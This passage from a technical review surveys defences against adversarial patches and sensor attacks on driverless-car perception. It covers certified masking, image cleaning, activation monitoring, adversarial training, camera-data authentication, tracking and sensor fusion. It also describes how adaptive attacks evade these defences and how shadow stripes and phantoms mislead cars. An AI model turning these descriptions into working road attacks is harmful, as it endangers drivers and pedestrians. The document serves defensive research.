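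Another option is to guarantee an alarm instead of the right answer, which is easier to prove. In the PatchCleanser tests, a defence of this type called Minority Reports reached 74.3% certified accuracy against the 2% patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to images that the model misclassifies or labels inconsistently under different masks. But an attacker can trigger the alarm on purpose, and a driverless car then has nobody to take over.

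### How large a patch looks from the road

Certificates give the size of a patch in pixels or as a share of the image, but a printed patch has a fixed physical size. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a patch 0.5 metres wide spans 2,000 × 0.5 / Z pixels at a distance of Z metres. The table compares the patch's share of a 1920 by 1080 frame with its share of an image cropped tightly around a square sign 0.75 metres wide.

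| Distance | Width of patch | Share of full frame | Share of cropped sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 20 pixels | 0.02% | 44% |
| 20 m | 50 pixels | 0.12% | 44% |
| 10 m | 100 pixels | 0.48% | 44% |
| 5 m | 200 pixels | 1.9% | 44% |

In the full frame, the patch stays within a 2% limit until the car is less than 5 metres away, but many systems first detect a sign and then pass a cropped picture of it to a classifier. The patch always fills 44% of that crop, because the patch and the sign grow together as the car approaches. After the software resizes the crop to 224 pixels, the patch is about 149 pixels wide. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet had already fallen to 20.5% for a patch 112 pixels wide.

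By the same calculation, the standard 32-pixel certificate covers a sticker about 11 centimetres wide on this sign, at any distance. Signs may be easier to certify than ImageNet photographs because there are fewer types to tell apart. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 96.4% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. But certifying the classifier does not help if the detector has already missed the sign.

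ObjectSeeker protects the detector, but it is weak against the same sticker. If the attacker centres the 0.5-metre sticker on the sign, a strip 12.5 centimetres wide remains on each side. Any half-image mask that hides the sticker therefore leaves at most a sixth of the sign visible. At 50 metres, that strip is 5 pixels wide, and no detector is likely to recognise a stop sign from it.

A limit expressed as a share of the frame can also be too strict. At 50 metres, a patch covering 1% of the frame would be 144 pixels wide and could cover a sign only 30 pixels wide. No defence can certify an object that the patch may cover completely. In COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than 1% of the image, which partly explains the low figures for patches on the object. For driving, it would make more sense to fix the patch's size in metres and calculate its size in pixels for each distance.

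### Which threats the proofs cover

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) criticises certified defences for requiring strict assumptions and a preset size and number of patches. ObjectSeeker is a partial exception because its masks work without knowing the patch size, but its certificates still hold only for the patches that the tester specified. Certification also depends on the patch's shape. PatchCleanser certified 68.2% of a sample of ImageNet images against a square patch covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% when the attacker could use any upright rectangle of that area. A strip of tape like the one McAfee put on a speed-limit sign could stick out of a square mask.

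Defending against several patches is much harder than defending against one. PatchCleanser needs masks that hide two patches together, and its proof then requires correct answers under every set of four masks, which raises the number of combinations from 630 to 58,905 when there are 36 masks. On the same 500 images, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each and 63.2% for one patch of 2%. Neither VOT nor PatchCURE could certify any image against two patches 48 pixels wide. ObjectSeeker's published figures for two patches, including 5.1% for patches on the object, are estimates and not proofs, because the researchers checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of locations.

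| Threat | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small sticker on a sign | For some images | The patch must fit the stated size, shape and number |
| Screen that changes its pattern | For some images | The proof allows any colours in each frame |
| Pattern covering a whole car or person | No | No mask can leave a clean part of the object |
| False object | Not by ObjectSeeker | It keeps every box found on the original image |
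| Pixel perturbation | No | The changes extend beyond every mask |
| Long patch on the road that shifts a lane | No | These certificates cover labels and boxes, not lane positions |
| Stripes that confuse stereo cameras | No | These certificates do not cover distances |

Even for the covered threats, the proof assumes that every pixel outside the patch stays unchanged. A bright screen at night could violate this assumption by making the camera adjust its exposure, which would change the entire frame. ObjectSeeker's proof is also stricter than printed patches require, because it covers all possible pixel values within the patch, including many that printing and changing light rule out. Some objects without a certificate are therefore probably safe from printed patches.

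### From single frames to a drive

All these certificates apply to one image at a time, but a car acts on a sequence of images. Even when a high share of frames is certified, the rest will tend to come in runs, as missed detections do. If a run falls in the last second before the car must brake, the certificates for earlier frames may not help.

Frame certificates could nevertheless support a proof about the tracker. Apollo's tracker accepts an object after four detections in a row. If a sign has a certificate in four consecutive frames while the car still has room to stop, no patch within the limits can prevent those detections. The tracker must also match the four boxes to the same sign, and ObjectSeeker's basic certificate does not guarantee this because it allows boxes of almost any size.

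A manufacturer could check recorded approaches to labelled signs and count how many contain four such frames in time. This count would be more informative for driving than the share of certified images. Xiang and colleagues suggest saving computing time by running ObjectSeeker on only some frames, but the guarantee would then apply only to those frames, and the tracker might wait longer for its four detections.

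## Defences tested by experiment

Most published defences against patches have no proof of robustness. Their designers attack a defended model, count how often it still gives the right answer, and report the improvement. These defences often run faster than certified ones and assume less about the patch's size and shape. But the measured improvement depends heavily on whether the attacker in the test knew about the defence.

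### Two defences that failed against an informed attacker

Chiang and colleagues tested two defences that clean an image before the classifier receives it. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) relies on the observation that neighbouring pixels in a patch often differ sharply. It darkens the pixels where this happens:

x̂ = x · (1 − λ·g(x))

Here g(x) measures how sharply the image changes at each pixel, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The other defence, digital watermarking, blanks out dense clusters of pixels that have an unusually large influence on the classifier's error.

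The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that the defended classifiers still labelled correctly.

| Defence | Patch width | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker accounts for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 42 pixels | 78% | 14% |
| LGS | 60 pixels | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42 pixels | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 60 pixels | 45% | 5% |

The informed attack was simple. For LGS, the researchers included the smoothing step when they calculated how to change the patch. The blanking step in digital watermarking has no usable gradient, so they calculated as if that step left the image unchanged, and this rough approximation was enough. They also made the attack harder for themselves by placing patches only in the corners of the image.

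LGS's designers had also tested it against an informed attacker and reported that it withstood the attack. A designer's own adaptive test can therefore be too weak, even when it uses a respected method.

### How to test a defence fairly

In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the patch against the model and the defence together:

p* = argmax over p of E[ L( f( D( A(x, p, l, t) ) ), y ) ]

As before, A(x, p, l, t) is the image with the patch pasted in. D is the defence, f is the model, and L is the model's error compared with the correct answer y. An attacker who does not know about the defence leaves out D.

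Some defences make this calculation harder. If D contains a hard threshold, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation. If D makes random choices, the attacker averages over them, as expectation over transformation averages over viewpoints. If D raises an alarm, the attacker adds a penalty for triggering it.

A defence can also block the attacker's calculation while leaving the model's weakness in place. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called defensive distillation, which cut the success rate of pixel perturbations on one network from 95% to below 0.5%. The method shrank the gradients that attackers follow by a factor of about 10³⁰. An attacker may still find a working input by querying the model or transferring one from another model, so a fair test should include attacks that do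 not use the target's gradients.

The attack must also work on the undefended model. Hingun (2023) found in *REAP*, a benchmark of realistic patch attacks, that existing patches failed on most images, although they had succeeded nearly every time on simpler benchmarks. If a patch fools the undefended model in only 40% of images, a defence that leaves 60% of the answers correct has made no improvement. The trial also needs a random pattern of the same size as a control.

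A trial of a defence for cars should also report the false alarms, lost accuracy on clean images and added delay that the defence causes when there is no attack. Few trials report all three.

### Cleaning the image

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences on two driving tasks: estimating the distance to the car ahead with the model used in OpenPilot, and detecting stop signs with YOLOv8.

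Three of their defences are simple forms of image processing. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values, and randomisation resizes the image, pads it or adds noise at random. The fourth uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to reconstruct a clean version of the image. They also tried adversarial training, which changes the attacked model instead of the image.

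The table's distance columns show the average error under an attack that adjusts the pixels on the car ahead in every frame. A positive error means that the car appears farther away than it is. The stop-sign column shows the share of signs detected under the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues.

| Defence | Error within 20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Stop signs detected | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
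| None | +29.6 m | +6.8 m | 83.8% | None |
| Median blurring | +25.6 m | +2.0 m | 83.6% | About 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | +28.2 m | +0.6 m | 83.8% | About 20 ms |
| Randomisation | +4.7 m | −21.4 m | 81.3% | About 20 ms |
| Diffusion model | +8.4 m | −4.1 m | 90.0% | 1–2 s |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | +4.9 m | +0.8 m | 89.0% | None |

Blurring and rounding barely reduced the error at close range, where it is most dangerous. Randomisation removed most of the close-range error but made distant cars seem more than 20 metres too close, which could cause unnecessary braking. The defence itself probably caused this distant error, since weak random noise alone caused an average error of only 0.14 metres at 60 to 80 metres, but randomising those noisy images produced an error of −24.2 metres.

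Of the defences in the table, the diffusion model detected the most stop signs, but it is far too slow for use in a moving car. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 13 to 27 metres in the time the model takes to repair one image.

The distance results apply to an intruder who can write to the image data, since a printed patch cannot adjust itself to every frame. The sticker results are closer to a roadside attack, but the attack was weak. The share of signs detected was 84% under the stickers, compared with 63% under plain random noise. Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defences, so the gains may not hold against one. They also did not connect the models to a moving car, so it is unclear how the remaining errors would affect braking.

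### Finding and masking the patch

Other defences locate the patch and cover it before the detector processes the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine defences that have no proof of robustness, most of which work this way. It used 94 patches from 13 attack methods against 11 detectors. The attackers knew the detectors but not the defences, and designed their patches to hide people. The table shows the average precision for people, in percent. The lowest value is each defence's worst result against any attack.

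| Defence | How it works | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | |
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Segments the patch | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Detects the patch | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Known patch properties | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| AdYOLO | Detects the patch | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Segments the patch | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | Known patch properties | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Z-Mask | Known patch properties | 56.7 | 6.4 |
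| DIFFender | Generative model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

LGS came fourth, ahead of several much newer methods, even though attackers who knew about the defence had reduced the accuracy of an LGS-protected classifier to 3% five years earlier. The ranking therefore doesn't show which defence would do best against such attackers. In the benchmark's separate tests, adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. Defences with complex or random components held up relatively well, as did those based on properties that all patches share.

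NutNet had the best mean score and by far the best worst-case score, and it was among the faster methods. But it lowered the score on one detector, YOLOv7, from 65.1 without a defence to 63.7. PAD did almost as well on average but needed about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for driving.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but another defence protected people better. Covering a patch removes the misleading pattern but leaves a gap, and the detector still has to recognise the person from what remains visible. Accuracy at finding patches is therefore a poor measure of whether the detector will find the object.

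The researchers photographed 30 printed patches with a phone from 3, 6 and 9 metres. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch head-on, with average precision 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Cars usually approach signs from this angle. All three distances are shorter than the roughly 15 metres a car needs to stop from 30 miles per hour, so the test did not cover the distances that matter most, where the car can still stop in time.

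Masking can make a model less robust. In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer (2024) tested masking defences on optical flow, which estimates how objects move between two frames. The defences lowered output quality on clean scenes and made all but one of the tested models more vulnerable to patches.

### Natural-looking patches

Early patches looked like coloured noise, which defences such as LGS can search for. Newer methods use image generators to produce patches that resemble a dog or a cartoon. These patches look less suspicious to people and are also harder for defences to detect.

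The benchmark results suggest that defences miss natural-looking patches because these patches are distributed differently from the ones in their training data, not because they have fewer abrupt changes between pixels, as is usually assumed. A network trained to find noisy patches is unlikely to flag a picture of a dog. When the researchers retrained existing defences on their more varied collection, average precision rose by about 15%. This suggests that part of the problem is a shortage of suitable training examples, which is easier to fix than a basic limit on what a defence can detect. However, an attacker can respond by designing a new style of patch.

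In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) retrained SAC, a defence that learns to segment patches, on two attack methods and then tested it on attacks it had not seen. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a defence catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect defence scores 1. SAC scored 0.828 on the attacks it had learned from and 0.037 on the others. Against natural-looking patches on YOLOv8, it scored 0.055.

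Defences that search for optimised patterns may also miss attacks that need no optimisation, such as the plain stripes that confuse stereo cameras.

### Adding a test pattern to the image

Feng and colleagues proposed a defence that works without recognising the patch. A patch that hides a person usually leaves traces in the detector's output, such as a box with a score too low to count as a detection. The defence finds these weak boxes, digitally inserts a small pattern next to each one and runs the detector again.

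One defence uses two kinds of pattern. A "canary" is a picture of an object, such as a zebra, that the detector finds in a clean image but misses when an adversarial patch is nearby. If the detector misses the zebra, the defence raises an alarm. A "woodpecker" counteracts the patch so that the detector can find the person it was hiding. The woodpecker is more useful to a car, because the planner can respond more sensibly to a pedestrian than to a general warning.

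| Defence | F1, known attacks | F1, unseen attacks | False alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 0.610 | 0.617 | 5.8% |
| SAC | 0.828 | 0.037 | 0.4% |
| Canary | 0.953 | 0.926 | 4.9% |
| Woodpecker | 0.895 | 0.873 | 1.4% |
| Canary and woodpecker | 0.961 | 0.947 | 5.5% |

Most of these tests involved people, but the combined defence also scored 0.965 on 100 driving images with patches that hid cars. It took about 0.1 seconds per image on one graphics processor.

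In an unusually thorough adaptive test, Feng and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the detector, the defence and every prepared pattern, and built new patches for 488 images. The attack evaded the defence in 338 images when it always put the same canary in the same place, and in 228 when it used a fixed woodpecker. But when the defence chose at random between two positions, and for the canary also among three animals, the attack never succeeded, even after more than 900 hours of computing against the canaries and 430 against the woodpeckers.

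An attacker could instead try to suppress the weak boxes so that the defence has nowhere to put its patterns. In 40 trials, this required patches slightly larger, on average, than the person they were meant to hide, compared with about a fifth of the person's area before.

The random version is among the better-supported defences without a proof, but a stronger attack could still defeat it. Its false alarms are a more immediate problem for driving. If a share r of frames contains a patch, and the defence catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are correct is

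r·t / ( r·t + (1 − r)·f )

The test set contained more attacked images than clean ones, so most alarms were correct. On the road, patches are presumably very rare. If one frame in a million contained a patch, and the defence caught 95% of patches with a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, only about one alarm in 58,000 would be real. At 20 frames per second, the car would get about one false alarm every second. It could not brake for each one, so it would need further evidence before reacting.

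### Monitoring the network's internal activations

A patch covers a small part of the image but has to outweigh everything else in it. To do this, it usually produces unusually large values, called over-activations, inside the network. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, used this effect to build Z-Mask, which finds a patch and covers it in four steps:

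1. For selected layers of the network, it compares each activation h with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the same channel on clean images: z = (h − μ) / σ. A channel is one of the many feature maps that a layer computes.
2. It averages these values over large areas and then over smaller ones, so that isolated peaks fade and connected regions stand out.
3. It combines a heatmap from the early layers, which shows precisely where the activity is, with one that includes deeper layers, which separates patches from harmless objects more reliably.
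4. If the activity in the suspicious region exceeds a threshold, it blacks out that region and runs the network again.

The table shows the results on Cityscapes street photographs with patches covering almost 9% of the image. The scores are mean intersection over union, measured outside the patch.

| Network | Defence | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | None | 0.778 | 0.761 | 0.532 |
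| DDRNet | Z-Mask | 0.778 | 0.731 | 0.691 |
| BiSeNet | None | 0.687 | 0.653 | 0.220 |
| BiSeNet | Z-Mask | 0.684 | 0.650 | 0.621 |
| ICNet | None | 0.785 | 0.746 | 0.430 |
| ICNet | Z-Mask | 0.785 | 0.768 | 0.747 |

Z-Mask recovered most of the lost accuracy and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. However, it lowered DDRNet's score when the pattern was random and therefore mostly harmless.

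It also distinguished photographs of real printed patches from clean photographs. For two detectors, a randomly chosen patched photograph had a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen clean one about 99% of the time. But the patched and clean photographs came from different collections, so other differences between the collections may have made them easier to tell apart.

### Attacks that try to keep activations low

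Someone who knows about Z-Mask would try to design a patch that fools the network without over-activating it. Rossolini and colleagues simulated this attacker by optimising

p* = argmin over p of [ α·L_model(p) + (1 − α)·L_mask(p) ]

L_model is low when the network makes the errors the attacker wants, and L_mask is low when the defence masks the wrong pixels. With α = 1, the attacker ignores the defence, and with α = 0, the attacker tries only to defeat it. The researchers tested 11 values of α. In a second attack, they replaced L_mask with a term that kept the alarm below its threshold.

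Neither attack lowered DDRNet's score further than the ordinary patch had. When a patch stopped triggering the alarm altogether, it also stopped harming the network, so an attacker apparently cannot do harm and avoid detection with the same patch. MaskNet, a defence that uses a second neural network to find patches, lost more accuracy under the same kind of attack.

This trade-off was observed in experiments and may not always hold. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know why patches affect some layers more than others. They also ran the adaptive attacks themselves, as the designers of LGS had done. In the later independent benchmark, Z-Mask came second to last and had the lowest worst-case score, although the attackers did not know about the defence. One reason may be that the benchmark's patches were designed to hide people, whereas the original tests mainly used patches meant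 to cause as many errors as possible. Z-Mask was also designed for convolutional networks, and it did worst on the benchmark's transformer-based detector, which is a different kind of network.

### Following a patch from frame to frame

Z-Mask has to run the network twice whenever it detects a patch, because the deeper layers reveal the patch only after it has affected the output. *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications* (Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo, 2023) presents ACAT, which avoids most of this delay. Z-Mask, or another defence, finds the patch in the first frame. ACAT then identifies the channels the patch activates most and looks for the same combination in the next frame.

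Each channel c gets a weight based on how much more active it is inside the patch than outside:

σ_c = N( mean of h_c inside the mask − mean of h_c outside it )

N sets negative values to zero and scales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. In the next frame, ACAT computes the heatmap

H = Σ σ_c² · h_c, summed over all channels

from one early layer, covers the highlighted area in that layer and lets the network finish. This takes one run instead of two, which roughly halves the processing time during an attack. If the highlighted area becomes too small, ACAT stops tracking, and the original defence takes over again.

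ACAT's designers tested it with the CARLA-GEAR tool on billboards in nine simulated scenes. The table shows the average loss in mean intersection over union, in percentage points, compared with scenes without an adversarial billboard.

| Defence | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| LGS | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Z-Mask | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| ACAT, started by Z-Mask | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| ACAT, started with a perfect mask | 2.0 | 0.7 |

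The gap between the last two rows shows how much ACAT depends on its first mask. In one BiSeNet scene, Z-Mask produced a poor first mask, and ACAT lost 5.9 points, twice the loss with no defence.

The simulated images were separate views rather than a video, so this test covered the channel weights but not the tracking. To test the tracking, the researchers pasted moving patches into three Cityscapes videos. ACAT outlined the patches more accurately than Z-Mask, even when ACAT updated its weights only occasionally. However, the scenes changed little, and every video contained a patch, so the test could not measure how often ACAT would cover a harmless object.

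Rossolini and colleagues tested patches that caused lower activations than usual, but they did not optimise an attack against ACAT. A screen that changes its pattern might be a problem, because each new pattern could activate different channels. Like the certified masking defences, ACAT cannot restore what a large sticker on a stop sign hides.

### Adversarial training

Developers can also train the model itself to resist attacks. They look for model weights θ that keep the error small even under the worst allowed change δ to each image:

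min over θ of E[ max over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

For patches, the allowed changes are any pattern in any position, up to a chosen size. Searching for the worst patch during training takes a lot of computing, but the finished model runs as fast as before. The model raises no alarm, so the car does not detect the attack.

In the OpenPilot comparison, training on a mixture of attacks reduced the close-range error from 29.6 to 4.9 metres and added no delay. With this training, YOLOv8 detected 89% of stickered stop signs, up from 84%, but its overall score (mAP) under the sticker attack fell from 89% to 82%.

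Training on a single attack could make the detector more vulnerable to others. Training on stickers alone lowered its mAP from 73% to 41% under a simple pixel perturbation and from 70% to 55% under random noise. Training on the mixture avoided losses of this size.

Chen and colleagues warn that mixed training can cause large errors at long range, because their model misjudged distant cars by an average of 43 metres in a test with weak random noise. Under three stronger attacks, the same model was wrong by less than 1.5 metres at that distance, so the result needs repeating before anyone draws a general conclusion.

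A bigger weakness is that the test and training images appear to come from the same pool of attacks, which the researchers made for the original model. A real attacker would design a new patch for the retrained model, so the reported gains are probably too high.

### How far the defences are from safety-critical standards

In 2023, Meyers compared a wide range of attacks and defences with the failure rates that safety standards allow. Every tested configuration of ResNet, a common image classifier, failed far more often than the standards allow, even on small benchmark images. The defences sometimes reduced failures, but all of them lowered accuracy on clean images.

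The survey used failures under attack as an upper limit for failures in normal use, so its results do not predict how often a car would fail in ordinary traffic. The stop-sign simulations showed that a classifier can make an error without causing the vehicle to fail. The survey also left out defences that use a separate detector, as many methods that find and mask patches do.

Later trials have not overturned that conclusion. In the OpenPilot comparison, the diffusion model missed 10% of stop signs with stickers on them. One detector was trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a model to treat altered copies of an image as alike. It found all the signs with stickers but missed about a third of the signs under random noise. The best mean precision in the 2025 benchmark was 76.5%. Industrial safety standards, by contrast, limit dangerous failures to a tiny fraction of one per hour.

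The later trials are also too small to demonstrate such low rates. If a defence has no failures in n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the random canaries and woodpeckers, which the adaptive attack never evaded in 488 images, that limit is 0.6%. To show that a defence fails in fewer than one frame in ten million, researchers would need about 30 million independent test frames without a failure. At 20 frames per second, that is more than 17 days of video, and they would need much more in practice because neighbouring frames are similar.

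## Which defences fit which level of threat

No defence of the vision model alone comes close to the failure rates that safety standards allow, so a manufacturer has to combine several defences. The right combination depends on the attack. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch, argued that a developer must settle on a threat model, an assumption about what the attacker can do, before choosing a defence. No threat model suits every system, so the developer has to justify the choice each time.

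The attacker's level of access is the best starting point for choosing a defence because it determines whether the defence can work at all. A cryptographic check on camera data stops an intruder from changing pixels, but it doesn't stop stickers because the camera records them correctly. The attacker's knowledge and the severity of the harm then determine how hard the defence must be to beat and how much delay and false braking are acceptable.

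### Matching the defence to the access level

An attacker who can write to the image data has broken into the vehicle, so the right defence is ordinary vehicle security. *Cybersecurity challenges in the uptake of artificial intelligence in autonomous driving*, a report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes an attacker who enters through a flaw in the car's entertainment unit, moves to the internal network and alters data passing between modules. The report's first countermeasure is to follow well-known security principles, ahead of any hardening of the AI.

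One such measure is to authenticate camera data. The camera and the driving computer share a secret key k, and the camera sends each frame with a tag:

t = MAC(k, n, frame)

MAC is a message authentication code, a function whose output, the tag, nobody can feasibly predict without the key, and n is the frame number. The computer recalculates the tag and rejects the frame if the result differs from the tag it received. Changing a single pixel changes the tag, and including the frame number stops an intruder from replaying old images. The check fails if the intruder controls the camera or the computer that holds the key, so the car also needs intrusion detection and signed software updates.

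Defending against an attacker who can touch the sensor requires different checks. A film stuck to the lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves behind it, so software can look for pixels that change too little as the car drives. A calibration check compares images from neighbouring cameras where their views overlap. A nearly transparent film could still pass both checks. Willers and colleagues mention stickers that partly cover a sensor but tested no defence against them.

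An attacker can also aim sound or radio waves at the camera. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied electromagnetic interference, which disrupts the transfer of image rows and leaves coloured strips across the picture. The researchers simulated these strips on 10,000 street images and tested three driving models. Depending on the weather, road type and time of day, the models' detection score (mAP) was 0.74 to 0.84 without an attack and 0.21 to 0.38 under a severe one. Motorway scenes were affected most. The attacker may need to get close to the car, since earlier researchers placed a device the size of a credit card near its camera.

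*AD²* tests a detector for this kind of attack. The detector compares overlapping views from three cameras and two successive frames, and looks for electromagnetic strips, ghost objects added to the image data and blur caused by sound waves. In the CARLA simulator, it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the detector had trained on the same three attacks and the attackers did not know it was there. Methods that looked for anything unusual, without training on the attacks, recognised the blur but could not reliably tell the other two attacks from clean images, so a new type of interference might go unnoticed. The detector raised no false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.17%, or about one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 frames per second.

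None of these measures suits a patch in the scene, which looks the same to every camera and stays in place from frame to frame. The model has to resist the patch, and the car also needs checks outside the model. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) tested one such check, tracking over time.

| What the attacker can touch | Main defence | Evidence | Remaining gap |
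|---|---|---|---|
| Image data inside the vehicle | Authenticated camera data, intrusion detection, signed updates | ENISA recommends established security measures but did not test them against pixel perturbations | Stolen keys, or a camera the intruder already controls |
| The sensor | Blockage and calibration checks | A film on the lens has hidden vehicles from a detector, but Willers and colleagues tested no check against one | A nearly transparent film may pass |
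| The path of light or signals | Sensor-level detection across cameras and frames | Liao and colleagues measured the damage, and *AD²* detected every simulated attack | Unfamiliar signals, informed attackers, real roads |
| The scene | Patch-resistant model, plus tracking, other sensors, maps and a safe fallback | Tracking stopped 58.5% to 68.0% of false lanes, and masking certified 18% of everyday objects with a patch on them | Errors that last, or that fool several sources at once |

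The attacker's knowledge mainly affects how a manufacturer should test the defence. If attackers can buy the car or use patterns made without access to its model, the defence must withstand an adaptive attack rather than rely on secrecy. A more severe threat justifies a more expensive and disruptive defence. A warning may be enough when a supervised car misreads a speed limit, but a patch that hides a pedestrian justifies a second sensor and some unnecessary braking.

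Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, rated types of defence on speed, adaptability to new attacks, interpretability and efficiency. They rated adversarial training and image cleaning high on speed but low on adaptability, and certified defences moderate on speed and low on adaptability. Only frameworks that combine several methods rated high on both. These ratings are the reviewers' judgements, and the reviewers add that nobody has tested the combined frameworks across the range of conditions vehicles meet. They also found that defences rarely extend beyond perception to planning or control, where a wrong output becomes dangerous.

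### Tracking over time

The shadow attack uses sunlight instead of a patch. Light passes through two slots in a canopy on private land and forms bright stripes on the road that resemble lane markings. In a closed area, the stripes led a 2022 Honda Civic running OpenPilot out of its lane and into cardboard barriers. This test went further than the earlier Camry test because the camera itself filmed the false lane. Drivers may not notice the stripes, since people who watched simulated drives missed them in at least 80% of trials.

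The researchers then applied several defences to images on which the attack had succeeded. Blurring and added noise stopped almost none of the false lanes. Reducing the number of colour levels stopped at most 18%, and JPEG compression strong enough to visibly damage the image stopped 39% to 45%. Tracking with a Kalman filter stopped 58.5% to 68.0%, depending on the lane model.

A Kalman filter predicts where an object should be from earlier frames and moves only part of the way towards each new measurement:

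new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the filter gives its prediction more weight. Suppose the car is driving parallel to a lane marking 1.8 metres to its left, a false stripe appears at 1.2 metres, and K is 0.2. After one frame the estimate is 1.68 metres. If the detector keeps reporting only the stripe, the estimate reaches 1.26 metres after ten frames, or half a second at 20 frames per second. A simple filter like this removes brief errors but only delays lasting ones, which may be why about a third of the false lanes got through.

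*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes that a monitor count an anomaly as an attack only if it lasts longer than the tracker keeps an undetected object. This avoids alarms about errors too brief to make the tracker drop an object. But if the tracker keeps undetected objects for 40 frames, the alarm comes two seconds late, and a car at 30 miles per hour has travelled 27 metres by then.

PercepGuard, a method by Man and colleagues, predicts an object's type from how its bounding box moves and changes shape, and raises an alarm if the prediction contradicts the detector's label. Feng and colleagues tested it on 147 sequences in which a detector mistook cars for pedestrians. It achieved an F1 score of 0.781, slightly below the 0.812 to 0.834 of their own defence.

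PercepGuard did far worse against attacks that don't change an object's label. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts the boxes around vehicles so that the car mispredicts where they are going. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 such scenes. In *FlyTrap* (2025), which is about cameras that follow a single target rather than driving, it flagged 2.8% of attacks. Both rates are below its reported false-alarm rate of 5% on ordinary driving video, so the alarms carried almost no information. Checks over time work when an attack produces a contradiction, so an attacker can avoid them by producing an error that stays consistent.

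### Other sensors

LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and radar with radio waves. A flat printed pattern barely changes either measurement, so both can still detect a car that a patch has hidden from the camera. They are much less useful for signs, because LiDAR can confirm that a flat plate stands at a junction but cannot reliably read what is printed on it.

Khan and colleagues distinguish two ways to combine sensors. Early fusion merges the raw or lightly processed data before detection. In late fusion, each sensor produces its own list of objects, and the software matches a LiDAR box to a camera box if they overlap enough:

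IoU( LiDAR box projected onto the image, camera box ) > τ

The car then needs a rule for objects that only one sensor reports. The table uses invented error rates to show why the rule matters. In this example, a patch makes the camera miss an object 90% of the time, LiDAR misses it 2% of the time, each sensor reports a false object 1% of the time, and the errors are independent.

| Rule | Object missed | False object accepted |
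|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 1% |
| Accept an object if either sensor reports it | 1.8% | 2% |
| Accept an object only if both report it | 90.2% | 0.01% |

The first fusion rule protects against hiding attacks and the second against false objects, but neither protects against both. If a car uses the second rule to avoid phantom braking, LiDAR doesn't help when a patch hides the vehicle ahead from the camera.

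When a neural network learns the fusion rule, an undamaged second sensor may not help at all. *AD²* tested Transfuser, a driving system that combines cameras with LiDAR, and attacked only the cameras. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and violations. Continuous blur reduced it from 100 to 0.13, and blurring only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, reduced it to 36. The test used a single route and some of its other results were erratic, so the exact scores mean little, but the size of the drop shows that a working LiDAR can fail to compensate for attacked cameras.

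Some attacks target both the camera and LiDAR. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) generated three-dimensional objects shaped like pedestrians and refined them using only the detectors' boxes and confidence scores. They report high success rates in making both a camera detector and a camera-LiDAR detector miss the object from four viewing angles. The objects were simulated and inserted into recorded street scenes. The result undermines the assumption that the two sensors fail independently, and therefore the 1.8% in the table, which relies on that assumption. It does not establish that an attacker could hide a real person or car from both sensors, because the detectors missed the attacker's own dummy.

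*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that creates a false object. Laser pulses add false points to the LiDAR data while projected infrared light shows the camera a matching shape in the same place. Khan and colleagues demonstrated a similar combination in a digital simulation. On a road, the attacker would have to keep both signals aligned as the car moves, which requires far more skill and equipment than a sticker. Few of the 48 studies Khan and colleagues reviewed attacked sensor fusion, which may partly explain the lack of simpler attacks.

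### Maps and remembered signs

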